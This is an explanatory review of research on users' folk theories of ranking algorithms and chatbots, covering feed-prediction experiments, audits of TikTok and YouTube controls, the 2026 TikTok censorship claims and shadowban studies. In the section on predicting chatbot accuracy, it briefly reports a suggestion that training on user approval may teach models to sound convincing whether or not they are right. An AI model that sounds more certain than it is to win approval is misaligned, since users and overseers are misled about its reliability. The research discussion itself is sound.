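| Pair | Post | Likes | Retweets | Real ranking | User's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Joke about a senator | 9,000 | 1,200 | First | First |
| A | Minutes of a committee | 12 | 1 | Second | Second |
| B | Mayor's wedding photo | 4,000 | 90 | First | Second |
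| B | List of closed polling stations | 700 | 1,500 | Second | First |

In pair A, one post is popular by every measure and the other by none, so the user is right. The user gets pair B wrong because people like the wedding photo but have no reason to share it, whereas they share the list because others need it.

The user's predictive accuracy is the share of pairs that likes and retweets put in the same order. If every pair resembles A, accuracy is 100%. If three pairs in ten resemble B, it drops to 70%, and on the B pairs alone it is zero, below the 50% expected from guessing. The theory's causal accuracy is poor in both cases because retweets never affect the ranking.

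The user can also break the correlation by acting on the theory. Suppose she runs a campaign and asks fifty volunteers to retweet its posts. Likes and retweets normally rise together because a good post attracts both, but the volunteers add only retweets, and the posts rank no higher. A theory that predicts well for someone who only watches a feed can therefore fail when that person tries to influence it.

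Popowski and colleagues found direct evidence that correlations helped people. In an earlier version of the experiment, participants did better than expected with an algorithm that divided likes by views, even though many of them had theories that did not involve that ratio. Accuracy fell in a follow-up that used posts chosen to remove the correlations with those theories.

Wrong theories of this kind also affect what users notice. If the company in the invented example switched from ranking by likes to ranking by retweets, the campaigner's predictions would improve, and she would have no reason to report a change.

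### How much carries over to real feeds

The researchers themselves decided which algorithms met which conditions. They classified ranking posts by how much they were about achievement as "available", reasoning that people often discuss how social media rewards sharing one's successes. They classified ranking posts by how much they mentioned time as "unavailable". Someone else could reasonably have judged either differently.

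The reasoning could also be circular, because researchers may conclude from people's failure to predict an algorithm that its idea could not have been available. The researchers registered their hypothesis in advance, which helps, and they give a reason for each classification. But they dropped the likes-divided-by-views algorithm from the final experiment, partly because it was unclear whether a formula with two features was compact. The remaining 25 algorithms are mostly clear cases, and real ones often won't be. A better test would measure the conditions separately. For example, the researchers suggest showing people a feed, asking them to list plausible algorithms, and counting how often the right idea comes up.

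Correlation may also partly explain one of the five successes. Participants did well at predicting the algorithm that ranked posts by writing quality, but few fully described it. Always putting the less toxic post first would have given the right answer in 85% of the pairs for that algorithm.

The task was easier than predicting how a real feed ranks posts. Participants knew that an algorithm had sorted the posts, and they got feedback on ten predictions. They also saw posts from the bottom of the ranking, which real users almost never see. Each pair combined a post from the top eighth with one from the bottom eighth. A real feed mostly shows highly ranked posts, and predicting the order of two of those should be much harder.

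In other ways, participants had less to learn from than everyday users do. They had about 20 minutes, while some people have used the same feed for ten years, and they couldn't like a post and see what happened next. The algorithms stayed the same throughout and were not personalized, so the same rule ranked posts for every participant in a group. Popowski and colleagues think people may find personalized feeds predictable because "it picks what I like" is a familiar idea, but they did not test this.

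Commercial feeds most clearly fail the compactness condition. X's feed, for example, uses about sixty weighted predictions. The most similar algorithm in the experiment combined a post's views, retweets and likes with its toxicity and how factual it was. Participants predicted the algorithm's output correctly less than 60% of the time, even though each part was familiar and the calculation was exact.

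Popowski and colleagues accept that many people can group most of X's predictions under one idea, engagement. This probably helps with extreme cases, such as a post with thousands of reactions against a post with none. It is less useful when one post has many likes and the other has many replies. Under X's August weights, a predicted reply counted ten times as much as a predicted like, and nobody could work that out from the word "engagement".

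Users of a commercial feed can probably tell roughly what kind of post does well, but not how the feed trades one goal off against another, and misaligned optimization can arise from those trade-offs. Popowski and colleagues point out that detecting an algorithm's errors often requires some knowledge of how it works inside, which their test did not measure.

They suggest that companies could design feeds around ideas people already have, or show users a score for each post and explain its weights more precisely. Companies may not want to, because the same information helps people game the ranking.

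### What surveys say people get wrong

Surveys can reach people who would never sign up for an online experiment, but they measure what people believe, not how well they predict. In *Investigating Algorithmic Misconceptions in a Media Context*, Zarouali, Helberger and de Vreese (2021) report a 2019 survey that asked a representative sample of 2,106 people in the Netherlands whether five false statements about algorithms in the media were true. About 54% agreed that algorithms are completely independent of human influence, and 53% agreed that they are always neutral and free of bias. Two of the other statements, that algorithms reason as well as humans and that they will replace media workers, are less obviously false now.

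The totals are hard to interpret because someone who guesses "true" or "false" at random will be wrong half the time. A figure of 53% could mean that half the population firmly believes that algorithms are neutral or that most people were guessing. The differences between groups are more informative. Among people with little education, 68% thought that algorithms were neutral, compared with 31% of the highly educated.

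Misconceptions were also related to where people got their information. Of those who accepted all five statements, 74% had no source of information about algorithms, compared with 20% of those who accepted none. People with more misconceptions were less likely to cite their own experience and more likely to cite friends and family. This fits the interviews in which less skilled users relied on what others told them, although a survey at one point in time can't show that friends and family caused the misconceptions.

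*The Ranking Effect* (2025) cites a survey by Liu and colleagues in which 44% of YouTube users did not know that the "Not interested" button was meant to influence their recommendations. A company that treats the absence of such clicks as a sign of satisfaction will misread users who don't know what the button is for.

Chatbots are newer, but people have already formed theories about them. In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults what a chatbot does when it answers a question. According to *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a blog post that analyses the data, 45% said it looks up the exact answer in a database. Only 28% chose the answer counted as correct, that it guesses which words should come next based on patterns it has learned. Another 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a human writes each answer.

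Regular chatbot users did no better, with 27% answering correctly. The database theory has some basis, because many chatbots can now search the web before they answer. But users who imagine a database will expect either the right answer or none, so they will be poorly prepared for a fluent but false one. The survey also found that 51% of people knew that an AI "hallucination" means making something up. This question partly tests vocabulary, since someone can know that chatbots invent things without knowing the term.

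Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *What do Americans think AI is?*, report that 48% of American adults had heard a lot about AI in February 2026, up from 26% in 2022. About half of adults used chatbots, and roughly five in six of those users were at least somewhat confident in their ability to use them. Someone who gets useful answers from a chatbot can reasonably feel confident using it, but that confidence doesn't show that they can spot wrong answers.

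### Predicting when a chatbot will be right

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 Americans each saw 40 questions with a language model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Some participants saw multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and the others saw trivia questions.

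The researchers used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC is the probability that a person had more confidence in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1, so the AUC works much like the percentage of correct pairs in Popowski and colleagues' experiment.

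When participants saw the models' normal explanations, they distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an average AUC of 0.59 to 0.60. The researchers then calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to possible answers, which users don't normally see, and got an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. So the probabilities contained a fair amount of information about which answers were wrong, but little of it reached the user.

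Participants did not know enough about the subjects to correct the model's answers reliably. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right in 39% of those cases. People who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly were not noticeably better at judging the model's answers.

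In a second experiment, the researchers varied the explanations. Longer ones made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers with only a statement of how sure the model was. Participants responded sensibly to wording such as "I am not sure", and their judgements were more accurate in the subset of cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence.

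Steyvers and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that training models on user approval may contribute to the problem, because people tend to prefer long, detailed answers. If so, this training would teach models to sound convincing whether or not they are right, and the users giving the approval would have difficulty noticing.

The three models in their study, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, are now old. Results for models have not changed much since. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviewed results for factual questions and found that models' confidence typically had an AUC between 0.70 and 0.85. Those figures don't show whether people have become better at judging newer chatbots.

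People find chatbots hard to predict partly because they expect a chatbot's abilities to be related in the way a person's are. A person who can solve hard equations, for example, can usually add up a bill. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI system's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they were not. In a 2024 experiment by Vafa and colleagues, people saw how an agent did on one task and guessed how it would do on another. They guessed well when the agent was human and poorly when it was a language model. In Popowski and colleagues' terms, "good at maths" is an available and compact theory of a chatbot, but it is not aligned because it does not match where the chatbot fails.

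People also misjudge how long tasks take with AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants expected simple tasks to take 43 seconds with AI, but the tasks took 86. When participants worked alone, they predicted 99 seconds and needed 94.

Many questions that people give to chatbots have no correct answer, such as how much risk to take with their savings. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked people to make economic choices for themselves and then to predict what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user. Accurate predictions earned a bonus. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Individuals also tended to predict something close to their own choice. The researchers describe both errors with one formula:

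prediction = ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × average human choice + r × (AI's choice − average human choice)

Here ρ measures how much people project their own preferences onto the AI, and r measures how much they account for its real difference from humans. Someone with accurate beliefs has ρ = 0 and r = 1.

Suppose people would invest an average of $40 out of $100 in a risky investment, and the AI would invest $70. With ρ = 0.5 and r = 0.2, a bold user who would invest $60 predicts 30 + 20 + 6 = $56. A cautious user who would invest $20 predicts 10 + 20 + 6 = $36. Both predictions are too low, and they differ by $20 because the users would invest different amounts themselves. The numbers are invented, but He and colleagues found both kinds of projection in their data.

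This resembles how participants assumed that an unfamiliar ranking used likes. People who don't know how a system works use the idea that comes to mind most easily, and for a chatbot that talks like a person, that may be what they would choose themselves. He and colleagues found no evidence that people with more experience of AI predicted its choices more accurately. Other participants, who predicted what humans would choose, projected their own preferences about as much but were substantially more accurate.

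## User claims tested against real platforms

Popowski and colleagues could mark each prediction right or wrong because they had written the ranking rules. Auditors of TikTok or YouTube don't have the rules, but they can still test a specific claim if they find something to compare the platform's behaviour with, such as a second account that differs in only one respect. Researchers and journalists have done this for three common beliefs: that the "Not interested" button does nothing, that TikTok's new American owners censored their critics in January 2026, and that platforms shadowban people for their opinions.

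### "The 'Not interested' button doesn't work"

TikTok and YouTube let users mark a recommended video as "Not interested", but users of both complain that similar videos keep appearing. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this complaint on TikTok with sock-puppet accounts. Simply comparing an account that used the button with one that didn't would have proved little, because their different viewing histories would have made their feeds differ anyway.

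The researchers therefore cloned accounts. They recorded the data TikTok's app sent to the company's servers while one account watched videos, changed it to look like it came from a new account, and resent it. This gave the new account the same viewing history on TikTok's servers. To check the method, they made four clones of an account that watched cooking videos and requested the next 200 videos for each. The clones' share of cooking videos was statistically indistinguishable from the original's and far higher than that of accounts with no history.

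Each run of the main experiment had three phases of 200 videos per account. In the first phase, an account searched for cooking, fitness or sports betting and watched 25 of the results. It then scrolled through its feed, watching every video on its topic and skipping the rest within two seconds. Of the 200 videos, 89 were on topic for cooking accounts, 89 for sports betting accounts and 76 for fitness accounts. Accounts that skipped everything got 17 cooking videos and three on each of the other topics.

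In the second phase, clones of these accounts tried to remove the topic from their feeds. Some skipped every video on the topic, while others watched each one and then marked it "Not interested". The clearest effect sizes come from a preliminary test with cooking videos, in which two more clones kept watching as before. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for clones that kept watching, 16% for those that skipped and 4.75% for those that used the button. Compared with continued watching, skipping cut the share of cooking videos by almost half, and the button cut it by 84%, to about the level of an account with no history.

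The main experiment had fifteen runs, five for each topic. The button and skipping both reduced unwanted content over time, but the button did significantly better in ten runs (three for cooking, three for fitness and four for sports betting).

TikTok's "Not interested" button works, at least for an account that uses it persistently. Scrolling quickly past unwanted videos, as some TikTok users in Vera and Ghosh's study did, also works, though usually less well. Few of the participants used the button, probably partly because TikTok puts it in the share menu or behind a long press on the video.

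People who use the button may still feel ignored. At 4.75%, about one video in 21 is still about cooking, and users see that one but not the ones the button kept away. Kaplan and colleagues similarly point out that a change can be statistically significant and still fall short of what users expect.

In the third phase, one account of each pair carried on as in the second phase, while the other went back to watching every video on the topic without marking any. If that account then got significantly more of the topic than its twin, the researchers called this a relapse. Accounts that had used the "Not Interested" button relapsed in five of the fifteen runs (two for cooking, two for fitness and one for sports betting), while accounts that had only skipped relapsed in eleven. Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your 'Not Interested' requests?* reported that unwanted topics may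 start to reappear within minutes after users stop pressing the button, but the accounts that relapsed had also gone back to watching videos on the topic.

This shows that earlier clicks don't always outweigh later watching. No account stopped clicking and then scrolled past the topic, so the test doesn't show whether the videos come back when a user just stops clicking. Someone who has become interested in cooking again would want the feed to respond to what they watch now, while someone who is trying to give up betting and slips back into watching tips would want the old clicks to count for more.

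The relapse counts are also rough. Each comparison involved two accounts with 200 videos each, and the researchers required significance at the 99% level. If the account that kept using the button saw ten videos on the topic, its twin had to see about 25 for the increase to count as a relapse, so smaller increases could have gone uncounted. But the test also treated every video as independent, and because videos in one account's feed are related, this can make chance differences look significant. The accounts also did much less than real users, who like videos, follow people and find new interests.

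### Why two YouTube studies disagree

One experiment found that YouTube's "Not interested" button prevented 11% of unwanted recommendations, and another found that it removed 88%. Both took place around the same time, so a change to YouTube probably doesn't explain the difference.

The lower figure comes from an experiment that Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, reported in 2022. Volunteers installed a Mozilla browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos, and Mozilla randomly assigned them to five groups. In four groups, the button secretly activated one of YouTube's own controls. In the fifth, it sent YouTube nothing. Research assistants then compared about 40,000 pairs of videos, each containing one that a volunteer had rejected and one that YouTube recommended later. A pair counted as a bad recommendation if the two videos were too similar.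 Mozilla's *Does this button work?* gives the percentage of bad recommendations that each control prevented, compared with the group whose button did nothing.

The higher figure comes from Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*. Their sock-puppet accounts each watched 40 videos on one topic: the alt-right, opposition to religion, the political left or the political right. Each account then tried one method of getting rid of the topic, repeating it 40 times. The researchers recorded the top ten recommendations on each account's homepage before and after. In a separate survey, American YouTube users rated how well each control had worked for them.

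| YouTube control | Bad recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Fall in topic's share of homepage (Liu and colleagues) | Users' rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% | 4.10 |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% | 3.76 |
| Dislike | 12% | 45% for watched videos, 30% for recommended ones | 2.52 |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% | 3.42 |

The gap probably comes mainly from how people use the button. The sock puppets clicked "Not interested" repeatedly on a single topic and watched nothing in between. Mozilla's volunteers clicked when they felt like it, on any subject, and otherwise used YouTube as usual. Liu and colleagues point out that the volunteers may have kept watching videos similar to the ones they had rejected. Volunteers could also use YouTube's own buttons, even in the group whose extra button did nothing, which would have made the groups more alike.

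Both figures can be true of the same button. If each click removes 11% of the unwanted recommendations that are left, 89% of them remain after each click. After 18 clicks, 0.89^18, or about 12%, of the original number remain, which is a reduction of 88%. Nobody has shown that clicks on YouTube compound this way, but the example shows how much repeated clicking could matter.

The studies also differed in which recommendations they measured and when. The 88% applies only to the homepage. When Liu and colleagues checked the recommendations beside a video while it played, none of the methods made a significant difference. They suspect that these recommendations depend mostly on the video that is playing. Mozilla counted both kinds, and its fuller account of the experiment, *Meager and inadequate*, reports that the controls worked slightly better on the homepage. Mozilla also followed recommendations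 for more than four weeks after a rejection, while Liu and colleagues measured the effect as soon as their accounts had finished clicking.

"Don't recommend channel" was the most effective control in Mozilla's study but much less effective than "Not interested" in the sock puppet study, perhaps because the researchers defined unwanted videos differently. The sock puppet study looked for videos on a whole topic, such as the political left, which has many channels. Sock puppets that used "Don't recommend channel" got almost nothing more from the channels they had blocked, but other channels on the topic kept appearing. Mozilla looked for videos similar to a particular rejected one, and these often come from the same channel. The different definitions can be only part of the explanation, because the control was also the most effective in Mozilla's study at reducing similar videos from different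 channels.

Both figures have weaknesses. Liu and colleagues used five accounts per topic for each method, so their percentages for each topic are based on 50 recommendations. "Not interested" reduced the number of recommendations on the topic from 21 to one for opposition to religion, but only from 14 to five for the political left. Mozilla's percentages apply to pairs that its assistants reviewed, and it used a machine-learning model to help find pairs worth reviewing. By the model's estimate, only about 2.3% of all recommendations were bad in the group whose button did nothing.

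Many of the people Mozilla surveyed felt that YouTube's controls did not change their recommendations at all, and Mozilla concluded that they were right. Its results don't support this, since every control had some effect, but they do support the milder complaint that an occasional click won't keep a subject out of their recommendations. Users in Liu and colleagues' survey rated "Don't recommend channel" above "Not interested", which agrees with Mozilla's experiment but not with the sock-puppet results. That makes sense if they clicked about as often as Mozilla's volunteers did.

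Many users did not know that the "Not interested" option existed. Mozilla found that people gave feedback more often when they had a button that was easier to use. Among volunteers who gave feedback no more than 50 times, those with the extra button gave it at a rate of 50 times per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 23 for those without it.

### "TikTok's new owners are censoring us"

On 22 January 2026, a group of mostly American investors took control of TikTok's US business. The Chinese company ByteDance kept 19.9%. One of the largest new shareholders was Oracle, the technology company led by Larry Ellison, an ally of President Trump.

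Within days, users were complaining that they could not post videos critical of Trump or of raids by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), or that these videos got no views. Others made similar complaints about videos on the fatal shooting of Alex Pretti, a protester in Minneapolis, or said that politics had disappeared from their feeds. Some could not send the word "Epstein" in a private message. Michigan Public's *TikTok is investigating why some users can't write 'Epstein' in messages* (2026), an NPR story, reports that they got a warning that the message might violate TikTok's guidelines. Trump's past connection with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein had troubled his administration for months, so users could cite an obvious motive for blocking the word.

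On 26 January, Governor Gavin Newsom of California announced a review of whether TikTok was breaking state law by censoring criticism of Trump. His office had tried to send a message containing "Epstein" and received the same warning, according to Engadget's *California will investigate TikTok's alleged censorship of anti-Trump posts*. His office called on the state's Department of Justice to determine whether this was illegal. Lawmakers in the European Union also called for investigations. Associated Press' *Censorship questions for TikTok* (2026) cites an estimate that daily deletions of the app were 130% higher than in the previous month, although the number of daily users still rose by 2%.

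TikTok said that a power failure at a partner's data centre had caused several bugs, including one that showed creators zero views on videos that people had watched. Oracle attributed the power failure to a winter storm. TikTok also denied having any rule against the name "Epstein" in messages and said it was investigating.

The governor's office had confirmed that a message containing "Epstein" failed, but it also needed to check whether messages without the name went through. Richard Lawler, a reporter for The Verge, tried other words. According to Daily Dot, TikTok also blocked many harmless one-word messages, such as "test", but allowed sentences containing the same words. The Express Tribune's *Is TikTok DM blocking word Epstein in US?* (2026) adds that sentences containing "Epstein" also went through. A ban on the name would have blocked those sentences and allowed "test".

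Lawler's test doesn't explain why some users in NPR's tests could send "Epstein" and others could not. It also remained unclear why a technical fault would trigger a warning about the guidelines. TikTok was still looking for the cause on 27 January.

*Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?*, by eight academics writing in Good Authority, provides the best evidence on public posts. They counted posts that mentioned "ice", "alex pretti" or "renee good", the name of a woman killed by an ICE agent in Minneapolis. They compared these with posts about "trump" and "epstein", and with nonpolitical posts, which they found by searching for "recipe" and "oscar". If the new owners were suppressing politics, the number of political posts should have fallen while the number of recipe posts stayed steady.

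Posts on all of these subjects fell to almost zero on 25 January, the day of the outage. Posts about ICE, Pretti and Good recovered about 24 hours later. Total views of both political and non-political videos also collapsed, then began to rise again. The analysis covered more than 100,000 videos, according to Michigan Public's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026). Nothing on 22 January, when the ownership changed, suggested that TikTok had begun blocking these topics on a large scale.

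The users had therefore reported real symptoms. Uploads had failed, view counts had shown zero and messages had not arrived. The outage explains the first two better than censorship does, because it also accounts for the missing recipes.

The analysis could still have missed a smaller or more selective kind of censorship. If harsh critics of ICE wrote 10% of the posts mentioning it and TikTok removed a quarter of those, the total would fall by only 2.5%, which would be hard to see amid the daily fluctuations. The researchers also note that TikTok could have suppressed posts against Trump while promoting posts in his favour without the analysis showing it, since both contain his name. They could not see private messages or individual users' feeds, and they tested only a few keywords. Benjamin Guinaudeau, one of the eight, told NPR that they could detect massive changes but subtle ones were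 "nearly impossible to detect" without more data from TikTok.

To attribute a political slant on TikTok to its new owners, an auditor would have to show that the slant changed after the sale. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran 323 experiments with sock-puppet accounts and found that partisan skews existed well before the sale.

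The Good Authority researchers worry that false accusations can encourage real misconduct, an effect they call the "Suspect's Dividend". If people will accuse a company of helping the government whether it does or not, the company has less to lose by helping. The name reverses the "liar's dividend", the advantage liars gain when fakes are so common that they can dismiss genuine evidence as fake.

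Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose a company would gain $10 million by quietly favouring the government, but would lose $50 million if the public believed it had done so. There is a 50% chance that the public would believe this if the company were guilty, and a 10% chance if it were innocent. Misconduct then adds 40 percentage points to the risk, at an expected cost of $20 million, so it doesn't pay. Now suppose false accusations raise the chance that the public would believe an innocent company guilty to 40%. Misconduct then adds only 10 points, at an expected cost of $5 million, which leaves the company with an expected net gain of $5 million.

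The researchers have no data on whether any company has reasoned this way. The argument also depends on people still believing an accusation after it has been refuted. And accusations can make real misconduct easier to catch, which would raise the first probability too. In this case, they prompted eight academics to check TikTok's behaviour within a week, which a company with something to hide would not have wanted.

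### "I've been shadowbanned"

The suspicion behind the TikTok complaints is much older than the sale. Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, note that platforms increasingly limit the distribution of "borderline" posts instead of removing them. So users are right that a platform can reduce a post's reach while leaving it online, but they usually can't tell whether this has happened to them.

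Ibrahim and Girmay cite a representative American survey from 2022 on how users diagnosed their own shadowbans. The most common method, at 44%, was to notice a drop in engagement. Another 42% looked for their posts from a second account.

A drop in engagement is weak evidence of a shadowban if shadowbans are rare. Suppose a platform shadowbans 1% of its users and 90% of them notice a sharp drop, while 15% of everyone else also has a sharp drop that month because of holidays, dull posts or bad luck. Out of 10,000 users, 90 would have a drop because of a shadowban and 1,485 for some other reason, so only about 6% of the people with a drop would be right to blame a shadowban.

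The frequency of shadowbans is unknown for most platforms, but they seem to have been rare on Twitter. In a 2023 study that Ibrahim and Girmay describe, Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes repeatedly tested about 25,000 American accounts and found few shadowbans, mostly among accounts that behaved like bots. In an earlier study of 2.5 million Twitter profiles, researchers argued that much of the public evidence for shadowbans was no longer convincing once they defined and measured shadowbans carefully.

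Checking from a second account is a better test than looking for a drop in engagement, because it can show that a post is missing from somewhere it should appear. But the second account's feed is personalised too, so the post may be missing because the algorithm predicted that the account's owner would not like it.

Ibrahim and Girmay tested a political version of the claim, that TikTok gives one side of an argument less reach than the other. From 3 to 28 April 2026, they followed 67 accounts that took opposing sides on Trump, Israel and Palestine, or immigration enforcement. They recorded the views of 2,753 videos every hour, for a total of 556,946 observations, and divided each video's views by its account's follower count.

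Comparing all the hourly observations from each side produced what looked like overwhelming proof of suppression. For Israel and Palestine, the probability of such a large gap by chance appeared to be less than 1 in 10¹⁴⁰. Using a single value for each account instead nearly eliminated the gap.

The first analysis went wrong because it treated repeated observations of the same video as independent. A video with 5,000 views at noon will have about 5,000 at one o'clock, so the second observation adds almost nothing. Similarly, weighing one Dutch person and one Belgian a thousand times each would not show which nation is heavier. The 173,050 observations of videos on the three topics contained about as much information as 960 separate videos, and those came from only a few dozen accounts.

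The researchers demonstrated the error by randomly reassigning accounts to sides 3,000 times, so that any difference between the sides was due to chance. Analyzing the hourly observations still produced a significant difference 95% of the time. Analyzing the accounts produced one about 4% of the time, close to the 5% expected at its significance threshold.

The two sides also differed in ways unrelated to their opinions. The typical pro-Palestinian account had 3.6 times as many followers as the typical pro-Israeli one. Views on TikTok don't rise in proportion to followers, so dividing views by followers makes large accounts look suppressed. The pro-Palestinian accounts also posted mostly in Arabic, and the two sides' videos were different ages when the researchers began tracking them.

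To measure the remaining gap, Ibrahim and Girmay used a statistic called Cliff's delta:

δ = P(account from side A has more reach) − P(account from side B has more reach)

Each comparison pairs a randomly chosen account from each side. A δ of 0 means that neither side has an advantage, and a δ of 1 means that the account from side A always has more reach. For Trump, δ was 0.08, so a pro-Trump account had more reach than an anti-Trump account in about 54% of comparisons. For Israel and Palestine, δ was 0.06. Neither figure differed significantly from zero.

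This is limited evidence of fairness, because the Trump comparison included only 31 accounts. The 95% confidence interval for δ ran from −0.34 to 0.49, which means a pro-Trump account could beat an anti-Trump one in anywhere from 33% to about 75% of comparisons. The audit makes extreme suppression unlikely, but its data are still consistent with pro-Trump accounts winning 70% of the time. The immigration enforcement comparison included just 11 accounts, too few to support any conclusion.

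The audit did find that anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian videos got more likes, shares and saves per view than videos from the opposing sides. Ibrahim and Girmay think a keen audience explains their data better than suppression does. As they acknowledge, a platform could also demote posts for provoking strong reactions, and view counts alone can't distinguish that from a lack of interest.

The data come from after the sale, so they also provide a later check on the January accusations. Good Authority's comparison of political posts with recipes could detect a cut to all political posts but might miss one aimed at Trump's critics. The April audit compared the two sides with each other, so it could detect a large bias against his critics but not a cut that affected both sides equally.

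Neither study tested the Identity Strainer Theory, the belief that TikTok suppresses content related to marginalized identities. An auditor could group accounts by identity instead of opinion, but would need far more accounts to detect a moderate effect. A creator also couldn't use a comparison between groups to learn why a particular video failed.

A platform can investigate its own algorithm much more directly than outsiders can. Ibrahim and Girmay describe a 2022 study of a Twitter experiment in which the company had randomly kept some users off the ranked feed. The researchers estimated that the algorithm amplified right-leaning content in six of the seven countries studied, but they found no significant link between an individual politician's party and how much the algorithm amplified that politician. An outsider with only view counts could not have separated the algorithm's effect from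 the audience's in this way.

Individual users rarely get anything comparable. X partly addressed this in August 2026 with files that users can download from "Under the Hood". Creators who suspect a shadowban can now check their file for restrictions. But X produces the files itself, so users who distrust the company have little reason to believe one that shows no restrictions. Auditors could test the files by collecting them from volunteers and using other accounts to check whether posts marked as unrestricted appear.

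## How theories change trust and behaviour

Users' theories about a platform shape what they expect from it. A creator who thinks her audience has lost interest will probably accept a file from X that shows no restrictions on her account, but one who thinks X silences people like her may see the same file as part of a cover-up. When a system doesn't meet users' expectations, they judge the system, its owner or themselves, and may then complain, leave, change a setting or post differently.

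People also act on theories when nothing has gone wrong. Eslami and colleagues mention teenagers who believed Facebook favoured posts with commercial keywords and added product names to their own posts so that more people would see them. DeVito describes a user with much more at stake, who had to rely on her folk theory to decide how to present herself online and faced risks ranging from embarrassment to physical threats.

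### A protest against an algorithm nobody had seen

In February 2016, BuzzFeed News reported that Twitter would stop showing posts in chronological order and let an algorithm rank them by relevance to each user. The report was wrong, and Twitter only added small features that promoted relevant posts, but users protested under the hashtag #RIPTwitter. DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz (2017), in *Algorithms ruin everything*, collected 102,827 English posts from 71,171 accounts over five days. They classified 10,050 posts by hand and trained software to classify the rest.

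Nobody had used Twitter's new feed, so people were reacting entirely to what they expected it to do. Of the hand-classified posts, 68% were negative and fewer than 1% were positive. Among the posts that expressed a reaction, 31% expressed general anger, 13% named something valuable that the change would take away, and 12% complained that Twitter was copying another platform. Many users relied on Twitter to follow events live, and one imagined the new feed showing cat pictures before news of an earthquake.

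The researchers concluded that the resistance centred on violated expectations. This is convincing for the users who named what they would lose, but less so for the general anger. The researchers attributed that anger to a vague expectation that nothing would change, which could explain almost any complaint about a change.

About 23% of the hand-classified posts included a theory. Most of these theories were vague, but 31% included a criterion for choosing posts, such as popularity, the company's priorities or the user's interests. People with more specific theories tended to make more specific objections. When people accused Twitter of chasing money, 69% of their theories were that the feed would show what the company wanted. When they were simply angry, 47% of their theories were that the algorithm would affect the feed in some unspecified way.

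Specific objections are more useful to a company than general ones. Engineers can check whether a new feed makes it harder to follow a football match, but they can't do much with "Algorithms ruin everything". However, the study doesn't show that a detailed theory causes people to object more precisely. As DeVito and colleagues acknowledge, people may have objected first and then found a theory to justify their objection. The categories also overlap. Someone who complained that Twitter was copying Facebook almost had to believe that the new feed would work like Facebook's.

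Protests like this can change a company's plans. When Facebook introduced its News Feed in 2006, users objected so strongly that the company apologised and reworked the feed before relaunching it.

### Showing users the filter

The Facebook users who discovered the filter during the 2015 study also found that Facebook didn't work as they had expected, but they could see what the filter had done. They were surprised and angry at first, and most upset when posts from close friends and family were missing. The anger often faded, and Eslami and colleagues found that months later participants used Facebook more actively and felt more in control of it.

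*First I “like” it, then I hide it* (2016) studied people using an interface with "seams", visible hints about what an automated system is doing. Participants quickly developed theories about the feed and made plans based on those theories. The paper concluded that seams might complicate an interface but could also make it easier to use.

A theory that users form quickly may still be wrong, because users who see that the feed left out a friend's post don't know why it did. The participants in 2015 also spent one to three hours in the lab, much of it discussing their feeds with researchers, and those discussions may have affected them as much as seeing the filter did.

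### Explaining a disappointing result

In *How Much Information?* (2016), Kizilcec randomly varied how much 103 students on an online course were told about an algorithm that adjusted their essay grades. The students had graded each other's essays, and the algorithm corrected for harsh, lenient or inaccurate graders.

One group of 39 students saw their final grade and read that it came from their peers. Another 34 also read that a statistical procedure had corrected for the graders' bias and accuracy. The remaining 30 read all of this and also saw the original grades and the adjustments to them.

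The students then rated how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6. Students counted as disappointed if their grade was more than two points below the one they had given themselves.

| What students saw | Trust among disappointed students | Trust among other students |
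|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and explanation | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, explanation and original grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

When students saw only their grade, the disappointed ones scored 1.16 points lower on trust than the others, a difference of about one standard deviation. The gap disappeared among students who also read the explanation, but it was 1.12 points among those who saw both the explanation and the original grades. The amount of information had no significant effect on trust overall, perhaps because students who got the grade they expected had little reason to read closely.

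These averages are imprecise because the six groups had only about 17 students each. The gap closed partly because students whose expectations were met had lower trust with the explanation (3.70 instead of 4.18), although Kizilcec found no reliable effect on these students.

Kizilcec suggests that the original grades may have confused students or drawn their attention back to a result that seemed unfair. Students who saw these grades did rate their understanding lower than those who got only the explanation. But some may have noticed that their graders disagreed widely and reasonably trusted the result less. The experiment can't rule this out, because it measured how much students trusted their grades but not whether the grades were right.

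### Controls that do nothing

A control can also change what users expect from a feed. In *The illusion of control* (2018), Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues found that people were more satisfied with their feeds when they had controls, whether or not the controls worked. A popularity slider that only shuffled the posts raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. When a feed didn't match their expectations, users often blamed themselves, even if the control was random. Users who think they set a control wrongly have no reason to report that it is broken.

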